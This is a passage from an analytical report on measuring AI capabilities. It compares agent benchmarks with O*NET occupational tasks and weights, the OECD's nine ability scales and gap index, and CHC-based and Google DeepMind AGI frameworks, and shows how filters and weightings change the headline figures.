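If the inference is right, 56.5% is a generous figure, because a job family counts as covered once GPT-5 places a single benchmark task in it. GDPval alone covers 47.8%, or 11 families, so the other 42 benchmarks together add only two. Coverage of task statements would probably be far lower, since GDPval's developers found only 14% for the occupations they set out to test.

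GDPval also allows a small check on the matching, because its developers and Wang and colleagues classified the same 220 tasks by the same 41 activities. The developers found 26 of the activities in the tasks, and Wang and colleagues, using GPT-5, found 24. The totals are close, but the two lists may differ by more than two activities.

### Where the benchmarks are concentrated

The tasks are distributed much less evenly than the coverage figures suggest. Computer and mathematical work, which in these benchmarks mainly means programming, has by far the most tasks but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues single out three families of work that people do largely on computers but that agent benchmarks neglect.

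| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 270 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 130 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 60 |

The shares are out of 19,179 "examples", nearly twice as many as the model read, presumably because a task is counted once for each family it fits. They are also based on the sample, to which WorkArena contributed 300 of its nearly 17,000 tasks, the same number as a benchmark with about 500. The shares would be different if every task were weighted equally.

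Among the skills, getting information and working with computers dominate. They account for 3.1% and 2.4% of US work when Wang and colleagues weight employment by each activity's importance to each job. (The paper puts their combined share below 5%, but the two figures add up to 5.5%.) The benchmarks barely test interacting with others, although most jobs require it. The 85.4% figure does not reflect this because an activity needs only one example to count.

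The researchers think benchmark developers have chosen tasks for convenience. Programming tasks are easy to specify and software can check the answers, whereas it may take months to learn whether a manager's decision was right. MMLU's subjects similarly depended on which practice questions were free, but here an outside list shows what was left out.

The 7.6% employment share may understate the importance of programming, because better programming can speed up work in many other fields, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The study also excludes single-step tests, such as multiple-choice questions. AI models have answered many legal exam questions, so the 0.3% reflects a lack of tests in which an agent carries out legal work from start to finish.

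Even in the families with many tests, the tests are often simpler than the work. Of the benchmark tasks, 27.0% require only one of the 41 activities and 32.6% require four or more. Wang and colleagues also split recordings of agents at work into steps and treated tasks with more steps as more complex. Outside computer, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps. In software engineering, which had plenty of data, success fell sharply as the number of steps grew. To check this measure, they used a language model to compare pairs of tasks. Its judgments matched the ranking 82.6% of the time, so individual complexity levels are approximate.

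### What a digital-work filter removes

Current AI agents mostly work through software, so it may seem unfair to count bricklaying as a gap in their tests. Researchers therefore often exclude physical work before they calculate anything, and how much they exclude depends on the rule they use.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) surveyed workers about which parts of their jobs they would like to hand over to AI. It kept only O\*NET tasks that a person can do on a computer and that workers do at least once a month. This left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations, or 11% of the 18,796 statements in a recent release of O\*NET's *Task Statements*. It then dropped occupations with fewer than ten survey participants, leaving 844 tasks in 104 occupations, or 4.5% of the statements.

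Wang and colleagues also limited their domain tree to computer work, but they kept 5,806 statements, almost three times as many as Shao and colleagues had before the survey. The monthly rule probably explains part of the difference, because it removes work that people do rarely, even if a lot depends on it, such as preparing an annual budget.

GDPval's 208 task statements show how strongly the filter affects coverage. The figures in the middle two rows are upper limits because they are based on the assumption that all 208 would pass the filter.

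| Reference list | Task statements | Coverage by GDPval's 208 |
|---|---|---|
| All of O\*NET, August 2026 | 18,838 | 1.1% |
| Computer tasks, Wang and colleagues | 5,806 | 3.6% |
| Computer tasks done monthly, Shao and colleagues | 2,131 | 9.8% |
| GDPval's own reference list | 1,470 | 14.1% |

The same tests cover from 1% to 14% of the tasks, depending on how much of the economy the researchers excluded first. None of these figures is wrong, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell how much they left out.

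Restricting tasks to digital work also hides progress in robotics. For this reason, Wang and colleagues kept physical occupations when they compared benchmarks with employment, but only two of their 43 benchmarks involve physical work. Many more robotics tests exist, but most were unsuitable because they cover basic movements such as grasping, set the goal with a picture, or use very simple instructions like "pick up trash", which hardly correspond to an occupation's duties.

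People can also filter tasks by whether workers want help with them. Shao and colleagues asked workers to rate how much they wanted help with tasks on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. The Stanford SALT Lab, which ran the survey, reports that a benchmark called JobBench has since used the data to test agents on work that professionals want to delegate. This filter is sensible for choosing what to build, but it would be risky for monitoring because AI may also become able to do the tasks workers don't want help with, and workers would presumably want to know about that.

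### What a list of jobs leaves out

O\*NET defines a task as something people do in an occupation, so it doesn't list things AI systems can do that have never been anyone's job. For example, a program could hold a million conversations at once or coordinate thousands of copies of itself. Such a task could stay on the list only if people did it and at least a quarter of the surveyed workers in an occupation recognized it.

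This objection can be partly answered, because much of what AI does at superhuman scale is ordinary work in large amounts. If a system reads ten thousand contracts overnight, an analyst can classify this under a lawyer's duties. The category shows the type of work but not its speed or volume, which might be the more important change. No occupational category covers coordinating copies of oneself.

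Harmful activities are a more serious omission. Fraud and poisoning are not occupations in O\*NET, so an AI system could get much better at either without the change showing up in any category. Some harmful abilities are included, but only as part of legal work. For example, information security engineers and penetration testers both look for weaknesses in security systems by attacking them. If an AI system learned to break into networks, coverage or scores for that task would rise, and this would look like progress in a useful profession. Weighting by employment would also give the task little weight, because few people work as penetration testers. Anyone monitoring for misuse therefore needs a separate list of threats.

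The list also leaves out unpaid activities, such as caring for a relative, studying for an exam or talking to a friend, all of which AI systems can take part in. An analyst could count homework help as a teacher's or tutor's task, but the wages attached to that task would reflect what teachers earn, not how many students use AI.

New tasks reach O\*NET with a delay because they have to exist in workplaces before anyone can find them there. Release 29.3 added drone-related tasks that AI tools and subject experts had identified to 55 occupations, according to O\*NET's record of changes. The August 2026 release added emerging tasks for 49 occupations. In July 2026 the Department of Labor asked for public input on modernizing O\*NET, as NCDA's *U.S. DOL seeks input to inform modernization efforts for CareerOneStop and O\*NET* (2026) reports.

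Even ordinary work tasks can be hard to assign to a single domain. Wang and colleagues give the example of building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work because of its content or as computer and mathematical work because it requires programming. In their study, 77.1% of the benchmark tasks matched more than one domain. Counting all the matches is reasonable, but a media company's programming task can then make media work look tested when no agent has edited or produced anything.

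The activities are also hard to tell apart. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents*, an adaptation for testing AI, warns that people often confuse "analysis" with "investigation" and "appraisal". It defines analysis as interpreting evidence, investigation as reconstructing an event or pattern, and appraisal as judging something against a standard. An auditor who looks into a suspicious payment may well do all three.

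### What employment and wages add

Despite these omissions, occupations are useful for monitoring because governments record how many people work in them and what they earn. A monitor can therefore report what share of the workforce an untested occupational family employs. Abilities and threats have no such weights, although the OECD can use the occupational ones because it links its ability scales to occupations.

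Activities can have weights as well. Wang and colleagues add up employment across occupations, after multiplying it by O\*NET's rating of how important the activity is in each:

weight of an activity = sum of (workers in an occupation × importance of the activity there)

If negotiation has an importance of 0.8 in a job with 1,000 workers and 0.25 in another with 4,000, its weight is (0.8 × 1,000) + (0.25 × 4,000) = 1,800. This weight allows a fair comparison between activities, but the researchers warn against reading it as the number of people who spend their days negotiating.

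GDPval uses wages to choose occupations but not to weight them. Its open subset has five tasks for each occupation, regardless of the occupation's size.

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Total wages in the chosen occupations | Open tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | $62 billion | 25 |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | 25 |
| Professional services | 8.1% | $741 billion | 25 |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583 billion | 20 |

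An average over all 220 GDPval tasks gives real estate as much influence as professional services, where the chosen occupations earn 12 times as much in total. General managers and registered nurses together earn more than a quarter of the $3 trillion in wages that GDPval covers, but they account for only 10 tasks, less than 5% of the total. Readers could weight the scores by wages, which the paper reports, but each sector's score would still depend on very few tasks.

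The ranking of occupations also depends on whether they are weighted by employment or wages. Weighting by wages puts management first, and Wang and colleagues use it to argue that benchmark developers are missing the most valuable work. Weighting by employment gives more importance to low-paid jobs, including personal care, which agent benchmarks also neglect. A labor ministry worried about job losses would probably prefer employment, and an investor would prefer wages.

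AI may eventually change the weights. If it takes over much of an occupation's work, employment there may fall, and the occupation would then count for less just as AI becomes able to do its work. Weighted coverage would change even if the tests didn't. Employment figures are also updated regularly, and O\*NET's websites adopted new totals and projections for 2025 to 2035 in October 2026. A monitor who wants to compare coverage over several years should therefore use weights from one base year throughout, although these will become increasingly out of date.

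## The OECD's nine ability scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, chose abilities over tasks partly because a list of abilities can be much shorter. Its paper *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argues that people struggle to make sense of thousands of work tasks. It also argues that a single task often draws on several abilities, and that a new AI technique may affect those abilities very differently.

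### The search for one comprehensive list

The OECD's project on AI and the future of skills held a workshop in October 2020 to help decide which abilities to assess. The team hoped to find one comprehensive taxonomy that it could link to suitable tests. According to Elliott in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, this seemed realistic because psychology offered so many taxonomies. But the workshop's experts argued for combining several approaches, and the team changed its plan.

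The computer scientists objected that tests designed for people sample only a few abilities, and that examiners assume anyone who passes also has the others. A pupil who can calculate when two trains will meet surely knows that a train can't be in two places at once, but software might get the calculation right and still get this fact wrong. AI therefore needs to be tested on things that examiners rarely check in people, such as common sense.

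The experts also disagreed about whether to test abilities separately or through whole tasks. Elliott recommends both kinds of test, because failure at a whole task can have several causes. For language, his examples range from a vocabulary test to a work test for manufacturing technicians that lasts several hours and includes discussions about building a module from technical drawings.

Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* proposes a single list of 14 abilities for people and machines: memory, attention and search, visual processing, auditory processing, sensorimotor interaction, navigation, planning, language comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, learning and abstraction, quantitative and logical reasoning, understanding other minds, and metacognition (judging one's own abilities and limits). He and a colleague had compiled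 it by merging lists from human psychology, research on animal cognition and several parts of AI research.

Their main reason for separating two abilities was that a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. A chess program, for example, can plan well without recognizing anyone's emotions. CHC theory instead groups abilities by how people's test scores vary together, which Hernández-Orallo considers a poor guide for AI. Different abilities may look like one because people who have the first usually have the second, and similar abilities may look separate because people use different parts of the brain for them.

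This rule doesn't determine how long the list should be, so the two researchers also aimed for a manageable number. A program could read print but not handwriting, for example, yet few people would want a separate category for each. The researchers left out processing speed, which is part of CHC theory, because they didn't regard it as a proper ability. They kept vision and hearing as the most representative senses and left out smell.

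### Nine abilities with five levels each

On June 3, 2025, the OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine abilities. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop them. The nine abilities have much in common with Hernández-Orallo's 14, but the OECD added creativity and does not list hearing or navigation separately.

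Each ability has a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means AI can do everything people can do with the ability. The OECD rates the best systems of November 2024 in its *Overview of current AI capabilities* and describes the evidence in a separate chapter on the scales.

| Ability | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for about 20 types of language task |
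| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | Example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks, with an estimated difficulty for each question |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems work |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and ratings of 32 component skills |
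| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Research literature, workshops and interviews |

"Manipulation" means handling objects, while "robotic intelligence" means combining perception, movement, language and decisions to act independently.

All nine scales are covered if expert judgment counts as a measurement, because experts rated every ability. Benchmarks alone cover much less, especially at the upper levels. For manipulation, the OECD found no benchmark that comprehensively tests level 4 or 5. Splitting each ability into levels shows where such gaps are, and the OECD plans to use them to decide which new tests to develop.

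### The vision scale, level by level

The vision scale has some of the most detailed evidence. Its five levels mainly differ in how many tasks a system can do and how much variation it can handle.

| Level | What a system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task under tightly controlled conditions | Scanning barcodes |
| 2 | Specialized tasks with some variation in lighting and camera position | Detecting faces |
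| 3 | Several subtasks and types of image, with known variations | The vision system of a high-end self-driving car |
| 4 | Many tasks at close to human level, with large variations and learning from feedback | A kitchen robot that finds, tracks and inspects objects |
| 5 | Everything human vision can do, including learning to recognize new objects | Understanding any scene in real time |

Fisher, Cohn and Lochhead, who wrote this part of the OECD chapter, took 120 applications from a database of more than 600, focusing on those that performed their chosen task fairly reliably. Half were at level 2 and many were at levels 1 and 3, but only three reached level 4 and none reached level 5.

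They also divided vision into 32 component skills, such as detecting objects and analyzing motion. They rated these skills using their own literature review, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT 4o. A third of the skills were at level 2, and a few were at level 4 or below level 1. The researchers concluded that level 3 was the highest level at which AI performed robustly.

The rating therefore describes the best reliable systems. The typical system was at level 2, even in a sample that favored reliable applications. It is also odd to ask an AI model to assess AI's abilities, although the sample of applications pointed to the same result.

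### What a single level can hide

The OECD describes two different rules for assigning a level. In its overview, AI must have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level, while in its chapter on methods, AI at a given level can do everything up to that level. On the language scale, the experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 because the models reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't keep learning. The models got a 3 because they met most of the other requirements, but they would probably have got a 2 under the stricter rule.

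Ratings can also hide large differences between kinds of AI. AI's rating of 2 for problem solving comes from older symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules and are better than people at narrow problems such as planning deliveries. Language models can understand problems in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but the OECD puts the problems they can handle closer to level 1. The project team's blog post *From PISA to AI* rates them at level 1.

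AI's rating of 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, a Google system that invented surprising strategies for games such as chess. That rating would be too high for language models, which the OECD considers typical of level 2 because their output is useful and occasionally novel but stays close to what people have already written.

Two systems at the same level can also have little in common. ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, both got a 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT had a good memory for social information but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems. A system with the strengths of both would be a considerable advance but might still be at level 2.

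The nine ratings look similar partly because of how the experts defined the levels. They put past achievements at the lower levels and remaining problems at the upper ones, so AI was rated 2 or 3 on every scale. The ratings therefore don't show that AI is about equally good at vision and manipulation. A step from 2 to 3 may also be much harder on one scale than on another.

The OECD acknowledges a related problem with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. The experts expect AI to overcome it at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but they place the ability to evaluate one's own knowledge at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The same improvement could therefore count as the final step on one scale or a middle step on the other.

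### Old ratings and the reviewers' criticisms

The ratings are now about two years old, and at least one is based on even older evidence, since the OECD chapter names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the state of the art in metacognition. The experts did consider an early "reasoning" model, o1-preview, and judged it too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. AI models' success at the International Mathematical Olympiad eight months later is a good reason to rate AI again, although it doesn't prove that they had become reliable on everyday problems.

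*From PISA to AI* promised an update in early 2026 that would include reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project has a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI but no new ratings, so the update seems to be late.

In late 2024, before the release, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the indicators. Some assessed the whole framework, and others assessed individual scales. The OECD describes the limitations that emerged, including a lack of formal tests for abilities such as social interaction and creativity. It also plans to take better account of systems made up of several AI agents.

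Another problem is that the scales overlap. Social interaction draws on language, problem solving and a body, which other scales also cover, and the upper levels of problem solving require social understanding. One advance could therefore raise several ratings.

The human standard for level 5, the top level, also varies between scales. It is ordinary human sight for vision, a skilled person for manipulation, and a world-class creator for creativity. The creativity scale places the general population's ability at level 4, so most people would not reach level 5. This complicates the OECD's suggestion that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities.

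The researchers also drafted a scale for consciousness. The OECD included it in the technical report but left it out of the beta release, and its summary of the report gives no reason. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, therefore counts ten indicators. A plausible reason for the omission is that the other nine scales describe what a system can do, and a system might do everything a conscious person does without being conscious. Consciousness would also be hard to match to job requirements, and such matching is one of the scales' main uses.

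### Measuring the gap between AI and a job

In *The OECD AI exposure measure*, the OECD (2026) matches the nine scales to occupational requirements and calculates an AI Capability Gap index. A smaller gap means that AI is closer to what the occupation requires, so the occupation is potentially more exposed. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* refers to a "total gap index", which suggests that the OECD adds up the gaps for the different abilities. A simple version of such an index is

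total gap = sum over the nine abilities of max(0, required level − AI's level)

The official index may weight or scale the gaps differently. In this version, the gap for an ability is zero if AI exceeds the requirement, because being very good with language doesn't make up for being unable to lift a patient.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives a teaching example that predates the index. It takes one O\*NET task, adapting teaching methods and materials to students' needs and interests, and estimates the level the task requires on each of three scales. The gap on each scale is the required level minus AI's November 2024 rating.

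| Ability | Required level | AI's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for the three abilities | | | 7 |

The OECD calls its estimates of the requirements tentative. The total also depends on which type of AI is rated. The problem-solving rating of 2 is for symbolic systems, and using the blog post's rating of 1 for language models instead raises the total to 8.

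A total of zero also wouldn't mean that any single existing system could do the job. Suppose a job needs level 3 in both language and creativity and nothing else above level 1. AI as a whole meets both requirements, but a language model meets the first and AlphaZero, a separate system, meets the second.

### What nine scores leave out

A single set of nine scores for an occupation doesn't show how its tasks differ. For example, AI is rated 3 in language. If half the tasks in a job need level 1 and the other half need level 5, the average requirement is also 3, so the gap between the requirement and AI's rating is zero even though AI falls short on half the tasks. Using the highest requirement gives a gap of 2, but the gap would be the same if every task needed level 5.

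The nine scores also leave out the subject area of the work. A lawyer and a doctor may both need high levels of language and problem solving, but a system that has learned medicine can't necessarily draft a contract. The OECD considers the indicators too broad for judging specific AI applications and sees them as a way to spot larger shifts.

Adding up the gaps loses more information, because a total doesn't show which ability is missing. Digital Watch reports that office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The small gap for food preparation is surprising, since robots scored only 2 for handling objects. Such jobs presumably require little on most of the other scales, so their totals stay low even if robots can't do the essential physical work. The OECD recognizes that some occupations are more exposed to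 language systems and others to robotics, and the separate gaps would show this better than the total.

A single number is also easy to misread. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* says the measure identifies who faces "the most immediate displacement risk" and that the gap for office workers has effectively closed. But the index measures potential exposure and doesn't predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology. The "current" AI in the index is probably that of November 2024, since the OECD doesn't appear to have published newer ratings.

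### Are human abilities more stable than benchmarks?

The OECD argues that a framework based on human abilities will stay informative for longer than one based on benchmarks, because human abilities are "relatively fixed over time". This is partly convincing. Artificial Analysis had to replace many of its tests within a year because models had mastered them. "Vision" and "social interaction" will still be useful categories in ten years, and AI can't exceed level 5 until it matches people.

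The levels below 5 are much less stable because they describe the progress of AI rather than human development. The experts ordered these levels by how difficult the abilities had been for AI up to 2024. Later systems may acquire abilities in a different order, as language models already did when they reached level 3 in understanding problems but only about level 1 in solving them. The scales also still depend on benchmarks for much of their evidence. The OECD notes in the language chapter that a test's level may change when researchers make the test harder.

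Human abilities change too. Hernández-Orallo argues that people remember fewer facts now that they can look them up, and that tests should allow the tools people normally use. A person with a search engine or an AI assistant sets a much higher standard than a person without one. If level 5 includes such tools, it will rise as AI improves, but if it excludes them, it will stay fixed and describe conditions in which few people work.

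Even a stable human standard would miss abilities that people don't have. The OECD distinguishes between doing human tasks faster or more accurately and doing things no person can do, and says it may extend the scales to cover abilities of the second kind. For now, an AI system could gain such an ability without its rating changing on any of the nine scales.

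## Lists of human cognitive abilities: CHC theory and Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The OECD's experts chose their nine abilities through discussion, whereas the list in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory comes from statistical analysis of people's scores on many different mental tests. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, reports that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the CHC approach over the past three decades. In 2025 a group of researchers turned CHC theory into a scoring system for AI, and in 2026 Google DeepMind published a list that draws more broadly on psychology and neuroscience. Both groups wanted to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI).

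### How test scores produce three levels of ability

Factor analysis starts with correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means people's scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they don't do so at all. In a made-up example, a large group of adults takes a vocabulary test, a general-information test, picture puzzles and number puzzles. The first two tests correlate at 0.7, and so do the two kinds of puzzle. All other pairs correlate at 0.4.

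The analyst assumes that a few hidden factors produce this pattern:

test score = loading × factor + remainder

The loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the remainder is everything specific to the test. With standardized scores, two tests of the same factor correlate at the product of their loadings. If that correlation is 0.7 and the loadings are equal, each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84. Two tests of different factors correlate at the product of their loadings times the correlation between the factors. If that correlation is 0.4, then 0.4 = 0.7 × r, so the factors correlate at about 0.57.

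Psychologists have to name the factors themselves, by looking at what the tests have in common. They might call these two "knowledge" and "reasoning". The two factors also correlate with each other, which a more general factor above them could explain.

CHC theory has the same structure on a much larger scale. It combines John Carroll's three-level model with an older theory by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has over 80 *narrow abilities* at the bottom, *broad abilities* in the middle and general intelligence, or *g*, at the top. The theory includes *g* because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others.

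McGrew's table lists 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, and several kinds of speed. It also includes vision, hearing, smell, touch and control of the body.

Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. If every adult answers a question correctly, the scores on that question can't correlate with anything, so the ability behind it won't appear as a factor.

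### Ten domains worth 10% each

In October 2025 Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, defined AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. McGrew is one of the 33 coauthors. They adapted CHC's broad abilities into ten domains, gave each one 10 points and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The latest version of the paper has these profiles:

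| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognizing letters, comprehension, writing, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, understanding other minds | 0 | 7 |
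| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognizing speech, speaking, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
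| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version gave GPT-5 a total of 58, the figure Fourati uses. In August 2026 the project's website still had totals for only these two models, so the profiles show how the list works but are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts six broad CHC abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues left out of their ten domains, but their appendix links CHC's "domain-specific knowledge" to their general knowledge domain and, more loosely, "psychomotor speed" to their speed domain. Smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, and physical coordination have no counterpart. By this count, the ten domains cover 12 of the 16 broad abilities.

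Coverage is lower for narrow abilities. The appendix matches its tests to about 45 narrow abilities, little more than half of the 80-plus in CHC. The comparison is rough because the appendix uses a newer edition of the theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues also added tests for which they name no narrow CHC ability. Avoiding made-up facts is worth 4 points, and the quality of a synthetic voice is worth 3. These additions make sense for AI, but decades of research on people therefore support only part of the list.

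### One domain and its tests

On-the-spot reasoning, which corresponds to CHC's fluid reasoning, has five parts. A system earns points by passing a test or reaching a set score. GPT-4 scored 0 on every part.

| Part | Test | Standard | Points available | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Logic questions from LogiQA 2.0 | 86% correct | 2 | 2 |
| Induction | Raven's Progressive Matrices | Rank among people | 4 | 2 |
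| Theory of mind | FANToM and ToMBench | 87.5% and 85.4% correct | 2 | 2 |
| Planning | Natural Plan and BlocksWorld | 90% correct on each | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptation | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Fewer than 15 errors | 1 | 0 |

*Theory of mind* is understanding what other people know, believe and want. In one test question, Mary picks up a can of moldy chips in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The system has to say whether she probably knows about the mold. She doesn't, because she can't see inside the can.

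In a Raven's matrix, the test taker works out the rule behind a pattern and picks the missing piece. The researchers keep two sets of these puzzles private so that developers can't train models on them. They present the puzzles once in words and once in pictures. For each form, a system gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points from the 90th. A model could therefore improve from the 51st percentile to the 89th without gaining a point, then gain one by reaching the 90th.

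The tests also set different kinds of standards. A score of 86% on LogiQA is enough for the deduction points if the model hasn't memorized the answers and still succeeds when the questions change slightly. The two theory-of-mind scores are only minimums, so a grader could reasonably ask for more. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems themselves and arrive at different totals.

### What equal weights decide

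*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that taking the structure from CHC has an advantage because psychologists set it before the dispute about AGI. This means nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing that a system does badly in it. However, CHC doesn't settle how to adapt the tests, weight the results or define success, so these still require new choices.

Fluid reasoning is a good predictor of how well people do on other mental tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this doesn't have to be true of AI. They weighted the abilities equally because they don't know which matter most in a machine, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

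Equal weights still depend on how many domains there are. McGrew's older list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, whereas the ten-domain list has two. GPT-5 scores 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval. If they were a single domain with a score of 20%, the total would be

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 20 + 40 + 60 + 30) ÷ 9 = 61%

GPT-5 would gain 4 points because of an edit to the list. Other weights change its total much more.

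| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% | 30 |
| Storage and retrieval merged, nine equal domains | 28% | 61% | 33 |
| Speed left out, nine equal domains | 27% | 60% | 33 |
| Half the weight on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 36% | 68% | 32 |
| Half the weight on the three memory domains | 25% | 48% | 23 |

In the last two rows, the remaining domains share the other half equally. Someone who mainly wants a well-read assistant could say that GPT-5 is two thirds of the way to AGI, while someone who wants an assistant that remembers last week could put it below half. In principle, different weights could produce any total from 0% to 100%, because GPT-5 scores 0% in one domain and 100% in two others. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 under all five sets of weights, so the ranking is much more robust than the totals.

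The unequal weights within domains also matter. Speech recognition is worth 4 points, as much as induction and four times as much as planning.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws its domains from CHC but gives half the total weight to a sensory and motor domain. Quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning share the other half. A system that is perfect at all four kinds of reasoning but has no senses or body would score 50%, compared with 80% if the five domains had equal weights.

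Fourati objects to averaging itself, because a high score in one domain can make up for a complete failure in another. He uses a family of averages instead:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p sets how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With p = 1, the result is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give weak domains more influence. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

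These figures depend heavily on how he handles zeros. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product, so a single zero makes the result zero. He replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth and gets 16% for GPT-5. With a floor of 1% and the latest profile, the geometric mean would be about 39%. No test can distinguish a memory score of one millionth from a score of 1%, so the exact figure means little.

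His underlying complaint is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely share it. They warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind released its list in March 2026 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients as well as behavioral experiments. Studies of patients are useful because an injury can remove one ability and leave another intact. Some people with amnesia, for example, can learn a skill through practice but can't learn new facts. This is a reason to separate the two abilities even if healthy people who are good at one are usually good at the other.

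Eight of the ten faculties are basic building blocks:

- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the senses or from text
- **Generation:** producing text, speech, movements and other actions
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters
- **Learning:** acquiring knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
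- **Metacognition:** knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- **Executive functions:** planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks

The other two are composites of several basic faculties. *Problem solving* is finding solutions in a particular subject, and *social cognition* is interpreting social information and responding appropriately. Burnell and colleagues say that even the eight basic faculties overlap and build on one another.

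Google DeepMind proposes testing a system in three stages. In the first, the system takes a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and come from private, *held-out* sets that the system can't have seen in training. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (high school in the US). The last stage places the system within the range of human scores for each faculty. If it outperforms 70% of the sample at reasoning, its reasoning score is 70%.

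A percentage in the ten-domain list is the share of available points a system earns, while in DeepMind's framework it is the share of people the system outperforms. GPT-5, for example, earned 40% of the points for visual processing. The ten-domain list also sets a higher human standard in places. Many of its general-knowledge points require the top mark on an Advanced Placement exam, which often means placing in the top fifth of test takers. A system could outperform the median adult on all ten of DeepMind's faculties and still miss those points.

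Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with invented systems, so they don't score any real model, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57%. A full evaluation would be expensive because it needs new private tests for ten faculties and a large human sample for each. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided much of that cost by using public benchmarks, but developers may have trained their models for those benchmarks.

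### Gaps, speed, creativity and propensities

The DeepMind researchers find useful tests for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) also include executive functions among the five areas with the largest gaps. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in those five areas and accepted entries until April 16, 2026.

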